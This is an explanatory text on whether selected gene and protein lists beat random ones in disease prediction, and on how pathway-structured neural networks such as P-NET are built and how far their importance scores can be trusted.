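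Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) compared the published lists with random ones in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*. They first tested three signatures unrelated to cancer, which came from the blood cells of people who had laughed after a meal, skin cells from different parts of the body, and the brains of mice defeated by other mice. All three were significantly associated with survival in 295 Dutch patients with breast cancer.

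They then compared 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random signatures of the same length each. Only about 40% of the published ones did better than the best 5% of their random counterparts, and 11 did worse than the median random signature. Longer random lists predicted more reliably:

| Random list | Share associated with survival (p < 0.05) |
|---|---|
| One gene | 26% |
| More than 100 genes | over 90% |
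| 714 or 1,345 genes | 100% |

An ordinary p-value compares a signature with one that has no relation to survival. Most random signatures in these data are related to survival, so even a p-value of 0.00001 is weak evidence that the chosen genes predict survival better than random ones.

### Why random genes predict

Tumours whose cells divide quickly tend to be more dangerous, and cell division changes the activity of thousands of genes. Venet and colleagues measured cell division with an index of 131 genes whose activity rises and falls with that of PCNA, a standard marker of dividing cells, in healthy tissue. In the Dutch tumours, 58% of all genes on the array were correlated with this index. After they adjusted every gene for the index, most of the published signatures lost most of their association with survival. Removing the known cell-cycle genes from a signature did not have the same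 effect, because so many other genes are also correlated with cell division.

A simple calculation shows why the length of the list matters. Suppose every gene has a correlation of ρ with the rate of cell division and is otherwise independent of the rest. The average of k genes then has a correlation with cell division of

ρ√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ²)

If ρ is 0.3, one gene is a poor measure of cell division, but the average of ten random genes has a correlation of 0.71 with it, and the average of 100 has a correlation of 0.95. Averaging cancels out the noise in the individual genes and keeps the shared signal, regardless of which genes the analyst draws. Genes with negative correlations work just as well, because the model can give them negative coefficients.

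Venet and colleagues stress that they have not shown that cell division drives breast cancer. Cell division carries most of the information about survival in these data, so a signature for stem cells or wound healing can predict survival even if neither influences the disease.

A paper defending one such signature, *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, objects that the three unrelated signatures had weak effects, that Venet and colleagues ignored whether higher activity meant better or worse survival, and that they tested those three in only one group of patients. It argues that a random signature would fail in another group. The criticism of the three examples is fair, but Venet and colleagues repeated the comparison of the 47 signatures in a second, larger group, where only about 30% beat the best 5% of random ones. A random list that measures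 cell division should also predict survival in any group where cell division does.

Random gene signatures do not reliably predict outcome in every cancer. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* compared a 36-gene signature with more than five million signatures built from random genes. Only 1,138 of the random signatures predicted outcome in each of three patient groups, and none of those did so in a fourth.

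Many studies still don't compare their selected genes with random ones. Amniouel and Jafri (2026), in *Development and validation of a highly accurate multigene gene expression biomarker*, used the LASSO and a tree-based method to predict which breast tumours would disappear after chemotherapy. They repeated the selection on 100 subsamples and kept the genes selected in at least 70% of them, which is more than most studies do. But their methods include no random panels, even though 849 of the 6,323 genes differed between the two groups of tumours, so a random panel could include some of those genes too. They tested the final models on 24 patients. The abstract lists 21 genes and gives a best AUC of 0.91, while the results section describes nine genes and an AUC of 0.88.

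### Ten genes for sepsis

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's own response to an infection. In *What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show*, Kolev, Naskinova and colleagues (2026) used public data to build a model that detects sepsis from a blood sample, then ran both tests on it. Their training data came from 242 patients with sepsis and 42 healthy volunteers. They kept the 9,983 genes that the equipment in a second study could also measure, narrowed these to the 300 that differed most between the two groups, and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which selected ten genes.

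They then applied the model, unchanged, to the second study, which had 28 patients with septic shock and 25 healthy people from a different hospital. The AUC was 1.000. They also tested the same procedure on 75 intensive care patients who had no infection, comparing them with the sepsis patients in the original data.

| | Sepsis or healthy | Sepsis or other intensive care patients |
|---|---|---|
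| AUC of the selected genes | 1.000 | 0.73 |
| Shuffles that matched or beat it | 0 of 1,000 | 3 of 1,000 |
| Random panels from all 9,983 genes that did | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Random panels from the 300 candidates that did | 67.6% | 15.8% |
| AUC of age and sex alone | 0.884 | 0.542 |

In both comparisons, the model clearly beats chance, but its genes do not clearly beat random ones. In the comparison with healthy people, the average random panel had an AUC of 0.960, and the average panel from the 300 candidates had 0.999. The cause is the same as in breast cancer but more extreme, since 83% of all the genes differed significantly between septic and healthy people. The selection mattered even less for longer panels. The share of random panels that matched the selected one rose from 4.4% with five genes to 47.9% with 50.

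Kolev and colleagues' conclusion that the genes are "close to arbitrary" is a little stronger than the evidence supports. No panel can have an AUC above 1.000, so a random panel only had to tie, and a test with 53 easily separated people can't distinguish a good list from a better one. Panels can differ more in the comparison with other intensive care patients, and there the selected genes beat 93% of random panels. This is just short of the usual 95% and is compatible with a small real advantage. However, the LASSO chose these genes to recognise healthy people, so the intensive care comparison doesn't test how well it can choose genes for that harder task.

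Refitting gives stronger evidence against the list. Kolev and colleagues repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of penalty strength, on 200 bootstrap samples. The refits selected between three and 19 genes, with a median of six, and 109 genes appeared at least once. The original ten genes were each selected in between 8.0% and 76.5% of refits. S100A8, the gene with the largest coefficient, was selected in only 41.5%, so a large coefficient did not mean that a gene was selected consistently. Yet 199 of the 200 refits had an AUC of 1.000 in the second study.

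### Who the healthy people stand in for

A doctor in intensive care has to decide whether an infection is the cause of a patient's severe illness, which is hard because fever, a fast heartbeat and failing organs can also follow an injury, major surgery or an inflamed pancreas. The doctor doesn't need a blood test to tell a patient with septic shock from a healthy volunteer.

The relevant AUC for that decision is 0.730 (95% interval 0.642 to 0.818), which Kolev and colleagues estimated by five-fold cross-validation. At a 50% risk threshold, the models correctly classified 98.8% of the sepsis patients but misclassified 70 of the 75 uninfected patients as septic. Even the threshold that best balanced the two errors, chosen afterwards on the same patients, misclassified 48 of the 75 and missed about 13% of the sepsis cases. The calibration slope was 0.24, so the predicted risks were far too extreme.

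A likely explanation is that the model learned to recognise serious illness. Anyone in intensive care looks very different from a healthy volunteer, so nearly everyone there gets a high score. The healthy people also differed in ways unrelated to illness. In the second study they were 18 years younger on average than the patients, and 80% were women, compared with 32% of the patients. A model using only age and sex would have had an AUC of 0.884.

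Age and sex don't explain the 0.730, because the figure was 0.733 when Kolev and colleagues matched each uninfected patient to a sepsis patient of the same sex and similar age. But the public data don't show how ill the patients were, so part of the 0.730 may reflect severity. The result also hasn't been confirmed at a second hospital, because the second study had no uninfected intensive care patients.

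A blood test could do better than 0.730. No data from the uninfected patients went into selecting genes or fitting coefficients, and a LASSO trained to separate them from the sepsis patients might choose other genes and predict better. Researchers who want a test for intensive care therefore need such patients in the training data as well as the test data, and adding more healthy volunteers would not help.

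### When any of several lists will do

A gene list can be useful for prediction without being unique, just as either of two equivalent blood tests can. Venet and colleagues accept this, writing that a marker "may be accurate without yielding interesting biological insight".

Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, combined eight breast cancer datasets, with 1,372 samples in total, to measure agreement between gene lists and between their predictions. Lists selected from separate groups of 600 samples shared only 17% of their genes on average. But with just 300 samples, models built on different lists agreed on 95% of the predicted outcomes.

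This defence applies only to prediction. A company that developed a drug against S100A8 because of its large coefficient would be relying on a gene that most refits left out.

A gene list also has to improve on what doctors already know. Pathologists have used cell division to judge breast tumours for decades, so a gene list that measures it again may add little, even if it predicts well alone. If a list is meant only for prediction, comparing it with a model that uses the established clinical predictors and no genes is more important than comparing it with a random list.

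### Five to twenty proteins added to a clinical model

Carrasco-Zanini, Pietzner and colleagues made this comparison for 218 diseases in *Proteomic signatures improve risk prediction for common and rare diseases* (2024). They used measurements of about 2,900 proteins in blood samples from 41,931 people in the UK Biobank to predict who would develop each disease within ten years. The clinical model contained age, sex, body mass index, ethnicity, smoking, alcohol consumption and, for some diseases, family history.

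To choose the proteins, they ran the LASSO on 200 subsamples and added up each protein's absolute coefficients. They put the top 20 into a model with the clinical features, then tried shorter versions with ten and five proteins. They tested all the models on people not used for selection or fitting.

Adding the proteins significantly improved prediction for 67 of the 218 diseases. The median gain in the C-index was 0.07, and the largest was 0.31, for coeliac disease. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the clinical models would find a median of 25% of future cases of these diseases, and the models with proteins 45.5%. The researchers chose among the three lengths using the test data, which favours the proteins slightly. Even so, chance alone should have produced at most about 16 significant improvements.

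The design avoids the problems of the sepsis benchmark in two ways. The people without the disease could have any other illness, as they could in a clinic, because they were not selected for good health. And since the clinical model already contained age and sex, the proteins could not improve on it merely by reflecting them.

The study did not compare the selected proteins with random ones, so it can't show that these particular proteins were necessary. Some indirect evidence suggests they are not interchangeable. Of the 501 proteins in the 67 models, 354 appeared in only one disease's model. In the model for multiple myeloma, a cancer of plasma cells in the bone marrow, four of the five proteins come from genes that are most active in plasma cells. *Plasma Proteomics Linking Primary and Secondary diseases* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested other proteins from the same cohort against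 random panels, predicting complications in people with diabetes, high blood pressure or abnormal blood fats. Ten selected proteins predicted better than random sets of ten across 100 draws, but the researchers had selected them with a mediation analysis, not the LASSO.

The clinical models were also fairly easy to improve on, with a median C-index of 0.64 across all 218 diseases. When Carrasco-Zanini and colleagues added 37 routine blood tests instead of the proteins, prediction improved for only 28 diseases. But the UK Biobank lacked the specific tests that doctors use for some of the diseases with the most impressive results, such as antibody tests for coeliac disease, so nobody knows how much the proteins would add to those tests.

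### Protein lists in other patients

Carrasco-Zanini and colleagues could test six of their 67 models in another British study, EPIC-Norfolk. The proteins again improved on the clinical model for five of the six diseases, although for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease the improvement was significant only over 20 years. Each disease had only between five and 236 cases.

*Proteomic risk score for early prediction of kidney disease progression* (Li, Richards and colleagues, 2026) tested a different short list, this one of proteins, more widely. It studied people of African ancestry with two risk variants of the gene APOL1, about one in five of whom eventually develop kidney failure. Of 7,549 protein measurements, 2,161 were associated with kidney decline or death in people whose kidneys still worked well. An elastic net reduced these to nine, which the researchers combined with age, sex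 and two standard kidney measurements.

In 171 people left out of the selection, the AUC was 0.865, compared with 0.662 for the usual clinical equation. In the UK Biobank it was 0.816, compared with 0.673, but only about ten of the 195 people there had an event. The comparison probably overstates how much the proteins add, because the clinical equation was designed for people with established kidney disease, while Li and colleagues re-estimated the coefficients of the same clinical features for their own score.

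Their results also leave open how much the choice of proteins matters. An older score with 65 proteins, only three of them among the nine, had almost the same AUC in the UK Biobank (0.800) as the new score. In an American cohort, however, the older score had an AUC of 0.520 and the new one 0.775. Li and colleagues also had difficulty finding suitable replacements for several of the nine, which would be surprising if all 2,161 associated proteins carried the same signal.

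Other protein models have done less well. In *Identification of a plasma proteomic signature associated with sudden cardiac death risk* (2026), a signature from the UK Biobank ranked people by risk much better than clinical risk factors did, but its net benefit was concentrated in a narrow range of risk thresholds. *Machine learning identifies proteomic risk factors across 23 diseases* (2026) describes a model trained on patients from Sweden and Turkey and tested on seven diseases in the UK Biobank. It separated patients from healthy people with AUCs above 0.7 for five of the seven diseases, but its accuracy was very low at identifying which disease a person had. The researchers attribute this to differences in how the proteins were measured and to small training groups for some diseases.

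## Building a network whose connections follow biological pathways

In a pathway network, a database determines before training starts which connections between genes and pathways may exist.

### Four genes and two pathways

Suppose a database lists genes A and B in pathway P, and genes B, C and D in pathway Q. An ordinary neural network would connect all four genes to both pathways, which takes eight weights. The mask has a 1 for every connection in the database and a 0 for the rest. Multiplying each weight by its mask entry leaves five weights:

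| Gene | Mask (P, Q) | Weights before masking (P, Q) | Weights after masking (P, Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.8, 0 |
| B | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.6 | −0.5, 0.6 |
| C | 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.9 | 0, 0.9 |
| D | 0, 1 | 0.7, −0.2 | 0, −0.2 |

Suppose a tumour has alterations in A, B and D, which each get the value 1, and none in C, which gets 0. The sum for pathway P is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the sum for Q is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, turns these into 0.29 and 0.38. If the output node gives P a weight of 2 and Q a weight of 1 and subtracts 1, the final sum is −0.04. The logistic function converts this into a probability of 49%.

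Training adjusts the five unmasked weights and leaves the other three at zero, so gene D can never affect pathway P. But the mask determines only which weights exist, so training can still push the weight of a documented connection close to zero or give it the opposite sign from the one a biologist would expect. The mask also keeps every pathway in the database, whereas the overlapping-group LASSO can drop a whole pathway.

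### The layers of P-NET

Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, built P-NET to distinguish primary prostate tumours from metastatic, castration-resistant ones, which keep growing despite treatment that lowers testosterone. The network has three parts:

1. Each gene has three inputs, which record mutations, extra copies of the gene and lost copies. With 9,229 genes, there are 27,687 inputs.
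2. The gene layer has one node per gene, connected only to that gene's three inputs.
3. Five pathway layers follow, from specific pathways to broad biological processes. Their 3,007 pathways and the connections between them come from Reactome, a curated database.

Each layer calculates

y = f[(M ∗ W)ᵀx + b]

where x contains the values from the previous layer, W the weights, M the mask and b a constant for each node. The symbol ∗ means multiplying entry by entry, as in the table above, and f is tanh.

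P-NET also makes a separate prediction after the gene layer and after each pathway layer, so that every layer is useful by itself. The later layers have fewer nodes and are harder to fit, so their errors count more during training. The final prediction is the average of these six predictions, one of which comes from the genes without passing through any pathway.

The mask makes the network much smaller:

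| Design | Weights |
|---|---|
| Every layer fully connected | over 270 million |
| Each gene connected only to its own inputs, later layers fully connected | over 14 million |
| P-NET | about 71,000 |

The first reduction requires no knowledge of pathways, because it only links each measurement to the gene it describes. The second reduction comes from Reactome and shrinks the network by a factor of about 200.

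Some branches of Reactome are too short to span all the network's layers. Selby and colleagues explain that P-NET fills the gaps with dummy nodes, each of which applies tanh again and so changes the value it passes on. With weights of 1, two dummy nodes turn a value of 0.8 into 0.58. DrugCell, a network for predicting drug response, instead uses connections that skip the missing layers.

### How DeepLIFT scores a node

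Elmarakeby and colleagues used DeepLIFT to find out which nodes matter. DeepLIFT compares a patient's prediction with the prediction for a reference input, then divides the difference among the nodes of a layer so that their shares add up to the whole. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) notes that the user chooses the reference, which should be a typical, uninformative value. For tumour data, an obvious choice is a tumour with no alterations.

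In the toy network, a tumour with no alterations has a final sum of −1. The example tumour's sum is −0.04, so the difference is 0.96. Pathway P contributes 2 × 0.29 = 0.58 of this, and Q contributes 0.38. DeepLIFT's "Rescale" rule then divides each pathway's share among its genes in proportion to what each gene added to the pathway's sum. P's sum of 0.3 consists of 0.8 from A and −0.5 from B, so A gets 0.58 × 0.8/0.3 = 1.55.

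| Gene | Through P | Through Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.55 | | 1.55 |
| B | −0.97 | 0.57 | −0.40 |
| C | | 0 | 0 |
| D | | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Sum | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.96 |

A simpler score would use the gradient, which measures how much the prediction changes when an input changes very slightly. But if a node's sum is 5, the slope of tanh is only 0.0002, so the gradient makes the node's inputs look irrelevant, even though removing them all would lower the node's value from nearly 1 to 0. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which describes the Rescale rule, explains that using the whole difference from the reference avoids this problem.

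Elmarakeby and colleagues scored each node for the whole dataset by adding up its contributions over all the test tumours and taking the absolute value of the total. Contributions with opposite signs cancel, so a node that raises the predicted probability in half of the tumours and lowers it equally in the other half scores zero, even though it affects every prediction.

They also corrected for genes and pathways with unusually many connections, which can get high scores just because the database describes them in more detail. If a node's number of connections was more than five standard deviations above the average, they divided its score by its number of connections. For example, if the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 8, the cutoff is 50. A node with 50 connections and a score of 5 would keep its score, but with 51 connections its score would fall to about 0.1.

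### Results in prostate cancer

The data came from 1,013 tumours, 680 primary and 333 metastatic. P-NET had an AUC of 0.93 and classified 83% of the test tumours correctly, compared with about 67% for calling every tumour primary. P-NET also did better than logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines.

The paper's text puts the test set at 10% of the tumours, or about 101, but a figure caption gives 204. Pedersen, Tesileanu and colleagues (2023), in *Reusability report*, reran the code and explained that the published scores came from a network trained on 807 tumours and tested on 204. The code splits those 204 into 102 for validation and 102 for testing. If the researchers used the validation half to tune the network, the published scores may be slightly too high. The effect seems small. Pedersen and colleagues trained P-NET from 30 random starting points and tested it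 on only the 102 test tumours. The area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of how well a model ranks cases, was 0.89, compared with 0.88 in the original paper.

Elmarakeby and colleagues also compared P-NET with a fully connected network that had the same number of weights, using training sets of 100 to 811 tumours. P-NET had a higher average AUC at every size, and the difference was statistically significant up to 500 tumours. This supports the idea that pathway knowledge helps most when data are scarce. However, the comparison was biased towards P-NET, because 71,000 weights give a fully connected network with 27,687 inputs only two or three nodes in its first hidden layer. A larger network, with 14 million weights, also did worse than P-NET. Neither comparison separates the benefit of biological knowledge from the benefit of sparse connections. That requires a comparison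 with a randomly wired network, as the next section explains.

The researchers then tested P-NET on two other groups of patients, one with primary tumours and one with metastatic tumours. It classified 73% of the primary and 80% of the metastatic tumours correctly. If 50 of 1,000 tumours were metastatic, a test with these error rates would find 40 of them, but it would also misclassify about 257 primary tumours as metastatic.

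*PR-NET* (2024), which presents a smaller rival network, reports worse results for P-NET. On five unfamiliar datasets, P-NET had an average AUC of 0.68 and found half of the positive cases. PR-NET found 72% of them, but its AUC fell from 0.94 on familiar data to 0.73 on these datasets.

Doctors normally know whether a tissue sample came from a primary tumour or a metastasis, so they don't need P-NET to classify it. More usefully, patients whose primary tumours P-NET misclassified as metastatic were more likely to have their cancer return, as judged by rising levels of prostate-specific antigen (p = 0.00008). However, the statistical test compared patients with high and low P-NET scores without adjusting for tumour grade or other known predictors, so it can't show whether P-NET would improve on what doctors already use.

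### MDM4 in the laboratory

The genes with the highest scores included AR, PTEN, RB1 and TP53, all known to drive prostate cancer. MDM4 was less expected. Its protein blocks p53, the tumour suppressor that TP53 encodes, and extra copies of MDM4 were more common in the metastatic tumours. Elmarakeby and colleagues investigated it in three ways:

- They reanalysed an earlier experiment that had tested the effect of overproducing thousands of different genes in prostate cancer cells. Extra MDM4 made the cells more resistant to enzalutamide, a drug that blocks the action of male hormones.
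- They used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable MDM4 in four lines of prostate cancer cells. After 12 days, cell viability was about 50% to 80% lower than in the controls.
- They treated several cell lines with RO-5963, a drug that inhibits MDM4. Cells with normal TP53 were more sensitive to it than cells with mutated TP53.

These experiments are good evidence that some prostate cancer cells depend on MDM4. They make MDM4 a plausible drug target in tumours with normal TP53, but they don't show that blocking it would help a patient. The drug experiment is less specific than the CRISPR one because RO-5963 also inhibits the related protein MDM2.

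They are much weaker evidence for the network, because the researchers didn't disable any low-ranked genes for comparison. Nobody knows how often a random gene would have given a similar result. Disabling ten high-ranked and ten low-ranked genes would have tested the ranking better.

A simpler method could also have found MDM4. The association between extra copies of the gene and metastatic disease had a chi-squared value of 40.8, which corresponds to a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Multiplying this by 27,687, to correct for testing every input separately, still gives a p-value of only about 0.000005. The knowledge that MDM4 acts on p53 did not come from P-NET, which can only use connections already in Reactome.

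### Networks that learn which inputs to drop

P-NET needs measurements of every gene, while other networks learn from the data which inputs to remove. Adding an L1 penalty to the first layer doesn't work well for this, according to *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018), because ordinary gradient descent shrinks the weights without setting them to exactly zero.

Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, solved this by giving each feature a direct connection to the output, alongside its connections to the hidden layers. LassoNet minimises

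prediction error + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|, with |Wⱼₖ| ≤ H|θⱼ| for every k

Here θⱼ is the weight of feature j's direct connection, and Wⱼₖ is its weight to node k in the first hidden layer. H limits how large Wⱼₖ can be relative to θⱼ. With the default H of 10, a feature whose direct weight is 0.2 can have hidden-layer weights of up to 2. If the L1 penalty reduces the direct weight to zero, the feature's hidden-layer weights must also be zero, which removes it from the network. Setting H to zero removes the hidden layers' influence and gives the ordinary LASSO.

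LassoNet's training alternates between ordinary gradient steps and a version of soft thresholding that respects the limit. It starts with all the features and gradually raises λ, whereas glmnet starts with none and lowers it. Lemhadri and colleagues found that starting with the full network gave better predictions. On a dataset of 77 protein levels measured in mice, a network using 50 proteins selected by LassoNet classified 95.8% of samples correctly, compared with 99.0% for all 77. LassoNet gives no p-values, and its creators advise checking the selected features by other means.

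Stochastic gates use a penalty closer to L0. The network multiplies each input by a gate with a value between 0 and 1:

gateⱼ = max(0, min(1, μⱼ + noise))

The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and training adjusts μⱼ. The penalty is

λ Σⱼ Φ(μⱼ/σ)

where Φ(μⱼ/σ) is the probability that gate j is at least partly open, so the sum is the expected number of features in use. If σ is 0.5, a gate with μ = 0.5 is open 84% of the time, and one with μ = −1 is open 2% of the time. Once a gate is reliably open, increasing μ further adds almost nothing to the penalty, so strong features escape the shrinkage that the LASSO causes. The noise also occasionally reopens a closed gate during training, which gives the feature another chance. After training, the noise is removed and each gate has a fixed value.

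The 2018 paper tested the gates on breast cancer survival, using gene activity and clinical features. The results are averages over five random splits of the data:

| Method | Features used | C-index |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 44 | 0.580 |
| Neural network without gates | all 221 | 0.612 |
| Random survival forest | all 221 | 0.626 |
| Neural network with stochastic gates | 2 | 0.633 |

The network with gates kept two features in every split, but the table does not show whether they were the same two. *GRAFT* (2026) uses the same penalty in a newer survival model. All patients in a training batch share the same gates, so the model selects features for the population rather than for individual patients.

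Both methods can shorten the list of measurements, but their hidden nodes don't correspond to pathways. Some researchers combine sparsity with pathway structure. Selby and colleagues describe ParsVNN, which starts from a pathway network and prunes redundant connections. It needed up to 90% fewer genes than DrugCell and predicted better on five datasets.

### Yeast, drugs and proteins

DCell, an early pathway network, predicts how combinations of genetic changes affect yeast growth. DrugCell extended the idea to predict how human cancer cells respond to drugs. *A review of deep learning applications in human genomics* describes DrugCell's two branches. One represents the cell's mutations through 2,086 biological processes from the Gene Ontology, a database of gene functions. The other is an ordinary neural network that represents the drug's chemical structure. A final layer combines them to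 predict the response. Only the first branch has named nodes, so DrugCell can't show which part of a drug matters in the way it can show which biological processes matter.

DrugCell uses six nodes for each process, while P-NET uses one for each pathway. Six nodes can represent several activities of the same process at once, but a single node's value is easier to interpret.

Some of these networks also use a different importance score, called RLIPP, which *Prediction of anticancer drug sensitivity using an interpretable model* defines as

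(P₂ − P₁) / P₁

P₂ is the correlation between the true drug response and a prediction made from one process's nodes alone. P₁ is the average correlation for the more specific processes that feed into it. If P₂ is 0.50 and P₁ is 0.40, the RLIPP score is 0.25. RLIPP therefore measures whether a process adds information beyond what those more specific processes provide, while DeepLIFT measures how much the final prediction depends on the process. A process that only passes on a strong signal can have a high DeepLIFT score and an RLIPP near zero.

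In 2023, Hartman and colleagues built BINN, a network that applies P-NET's approach to protein measurements. Their software can build a network from any set of pathways the user supplies. The choice of database can affect the results, but Selby and colleagues found surprisingly little research on it. Only 22 of the 86 papers in their review compared a new pathway network with another one.

### P-NET and PathNet in 2026

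Glettig, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework*, rebuilt P-NET so that it could handle more kinds of data:

| Part | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Combining the layers' predictions | Simple average | Weighted average, with weights learned in training |
| Gene regulation | Not included | Optional layer that links genes to the transcription factors controlling them |
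| Node importance | DeepLIFT | Integrated Gradients |

Transcription factors are proteins that switch genes on or off. The new layer uses the CollecTRI database to connect each gene to the factors that regulate it, and adds the result to the output of the gene layer. It is meant for RNA data, where the activity of a factor's target genes may be more informative than the factor's own RNA level. Integrated Gradients, like DeepLIFT, compares a patient with a reference, but averages the gradient over many small steps between the two.

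On the original prostate cancer task, the new version had a median AUC of 0.91 over ten folds, which shows no sign of improvement over the original version's 0.93. The other methods, including random forests and support vector machines, all had medians above 0.85.

Glettig and colleagues also predicted whether cancer cell lines had mutations in BRAF or TP53. Their network's AUC was 0.96 for BRAF and 0.91 for TP53, compared with 0.86 and 0.87 for a random forest. Adding the regulatory layer raised the BRAF AUC to 0.97 and left the TP53 AUC unchanged. The standard deviation across folds fell only from 0.04 to 0.03 for BRAF and stayed at 0.03 for TP53, although the researchers say the layer made performance significantly more stable. The most important genes for predicting TP53 mutations were MDM2, CDKN1A and BAX, all closely connected with p53. But the three highest-ranked pathways in the first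 layer included the transport of AMPA receptors, which are best known for their role in nerve cells.

PathNet, which *Knowledge-driven interpretable neural networks provide mechanistic insight* (2026) introduces, has no nodes for whole pathways. Each node is a measured molecule, and each connection is a documented relation between two molecules. The user first chooses a few central molecules. PathNet arranges the others in layers according to how many steps away they are, and passes information inwards. Each connection has its own small function:

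f(v) = w₂ σ(w₁v + b₁) + b₂

Here v is the level of the first molecule, σ is an activation function, and f(v) is added to the level of the second molecule. A biologist can plot f for any pair of molecules. With the usual activation functions, the curve can flatten out but can't rise and then fall, so it can't represent an effect that occurs only at moderate levels. After training, PathNet deletes a connection unless both w₁ and w₂ are large enough.

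It predicted whether breast tumours had oestrogen receptors with 95.2% accuracy, using 8,523 genes and 334 microRNAs, which are short RNA molecules that regulate genes. This task is easy because the final network included ESR1, the gene for the receptor. Using 913 metabolites to predict which covid-19 patients would need intensive care was harder, and the accuracy was 72.5%. A language model had helped choose the ten central metabolites, but three of them, including lactate, had no connections left after pruning.

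Simulations showed how much PathNet depends on its database. With the correct connections, the AUC was 0.976. With a wrong set that gave the informative molecules no short route to the central ones, it was 0.494, no better than guessing. But when the researchers randomised only some of the inner connections, the AUC was 0.979, so a network can predict well even if some of the relations it displays are false. The researchers also warn that PathNet ignores the direction of biological relations, so its curves show associations and don't prove that one molecule affects another.

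### How close these networks are to use with patients

None of these studies gave a network's predictions to doctors treating patients. DrugCell and the mutation tests of the new P-NET use cancer cell lines, and PathNet's creators present it mainly as a way to generate hypotheses. The original P-NET is closest to clinical use, with tests on tumours from two outside groups and a link to recurrence, but Elmarakeby and colleagues write that it needs further tuning and training first.

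P-NET's probabilities would also need recalibrating. For the external tests, the researchers trained it on equal numbers of primary and metastatic tumours, which tends to make the predicted probability of metastatic disease too high where fewer than half of tumours are metastatic.

Predictions for individual patients also depend on the network's design. Pedersen and colleagues compared P-NET with a graph attention network, which uses a different database of gene relations and combines them differently. The two performed similarly overall, but for 50 of the 102 test patients, their predicted probabilities of metastatic disease differed by at least 10%. P-NET misclassified some metastatic tumours that the other network classified correctly, and differences in the random starting points for training did not explain these errors.

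## Testing the explanations a pathway network gives

A pathway network's node importance scores can mislead even when its predictions are accurate, because training only reduces the prediction error and never checks the scores. Researchers can test them by changing one ingredient of the analysis and repeating it:

| Test | What changes | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The random starting weights | Scores that depend on chance |
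| Equally informative inputs | The data, so that every gene predicts the outcome perfectly | Scores that come from a node's position in the network |
| Shuffled labels | The outcomes, which the researchers reassign to patients at random | Scores that appear even when there is nothing to learn |
| Random wiring | The connections, but not their number | Results that don't depend on the documented biology |

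The first two tests come from *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* (Fortelny and Bock, 2020). The nodes of a knowledge-primed network represent individual proteins and genes instead of whole pathways. In the main example, the network uses gene activity in a single immune cell to predict whether the cell has just received a signal through its T cell receptor, which recognises signs of infection. Its median AUC was 0.984, about the same as for fully connected networks.

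### Retraining from new starting weights

When two nodes carry the same information, the random weights at the start of training can determine which one the network uses, much as column order can determine which copy of a blood test the LASSO keeps. Fortelny and Bock simulated a network with two such nodes and trained it repeatedly. The importance of the two nodes had a correlation of −0.79 across runs, so a run that made one look important usually made the other look unimportant.

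Their remedy was dropout, which sets a random share of the nodes to zero at each training step so that the network can't rely on either node alone. With dropout, the correlation rose to 0.99. In the T cell network, dropping 10% of the nodes raised the median correlation between the scores from different runs from 0.737 to 0.912, and the AUC hardly changed. But dropout makes the scores stable by sharing the importance between the two nodes, so it doesn't reveal which of them matters in the cell.

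Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) reviewed 25 networks of this kind in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* and found only one whose developers had run even this test of repeated training. They then retrained P-NET, the prostate cancer network from the previous section, 50 times with different random seeds. Its accuracy stayed about the same, and many nodes kept similar importance scores, but a considerable number did not. In the fifth and sixth layers, the most important node of the published network ranked second in the retrained ones.

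DTox, a network that predicts drug toxicity, was much less stable. The correlations between node scores from different runs ranged from −0.98 to 0.98, so the nodes that scored highest in one run sometimes scored lowest in another.

The seed is arbitrary, so there is no reason to trust one run over another, and an average over many runs is safer than a single run. However, averaging removes only random errors, and every run may overrate the same node, in which case the average will too.

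### Importance that comes from position

Some nodes get high scores because of their position in the network. Fortelny and Bock simulated a network in which one upper node received input from two lower nodes and another from eight. They made every input to the network equally good at predicting the outcome, so no difference between the two upper nodes' scores could come from the data. The node with eight connections still got the higher score.

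To correct for this, they compared each node's score on the real data with its score on these artificial inputs. However, the comparison could not single out ZAP70, a protein in the T cell network that is well known for passing on the receptor's signal. ZAP70 sits next to the output, where nearly all the information has to pass, and it got the highest possible score on both the real and the artificial data.

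Esser-Skala and Fortelny ran the same test on P-NET. They gave every metastatic tumour a mutation and extra copies of every gene, and gave the primary tumours no alterations. P-NET classified these artificial tumours almost perfectly, but its nodes still had clearly different importance scores, and the differences were similar each time the network was retrained. The top nodes scored much higher on the real data than on the artificial data, which suggests that their importance did not come only from their position in the network. Many lower-ranked nodes scored the same or lower on the real data.

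P-NET corrects for nodes with unusually many connections, but it counts only direct ones. Esser-Skala and Fortelny found that the scores depended more on indirect connections. A node with two direct inputs that each collect information from 200 genes can receive information from up to 400 genes, which a count of direct inputs would miss.

### Scores from shuffled labels

When the researchers shuffled the labels, P-NET's AUC on the test tumours was close to 0.5, which is no better than chance. It still produced importance scores on about the same scale as those from the real labels, and they were again similar across retrainings. These scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the scores from the real labels, compared with 0.25 for the scores from equally informative inputs.

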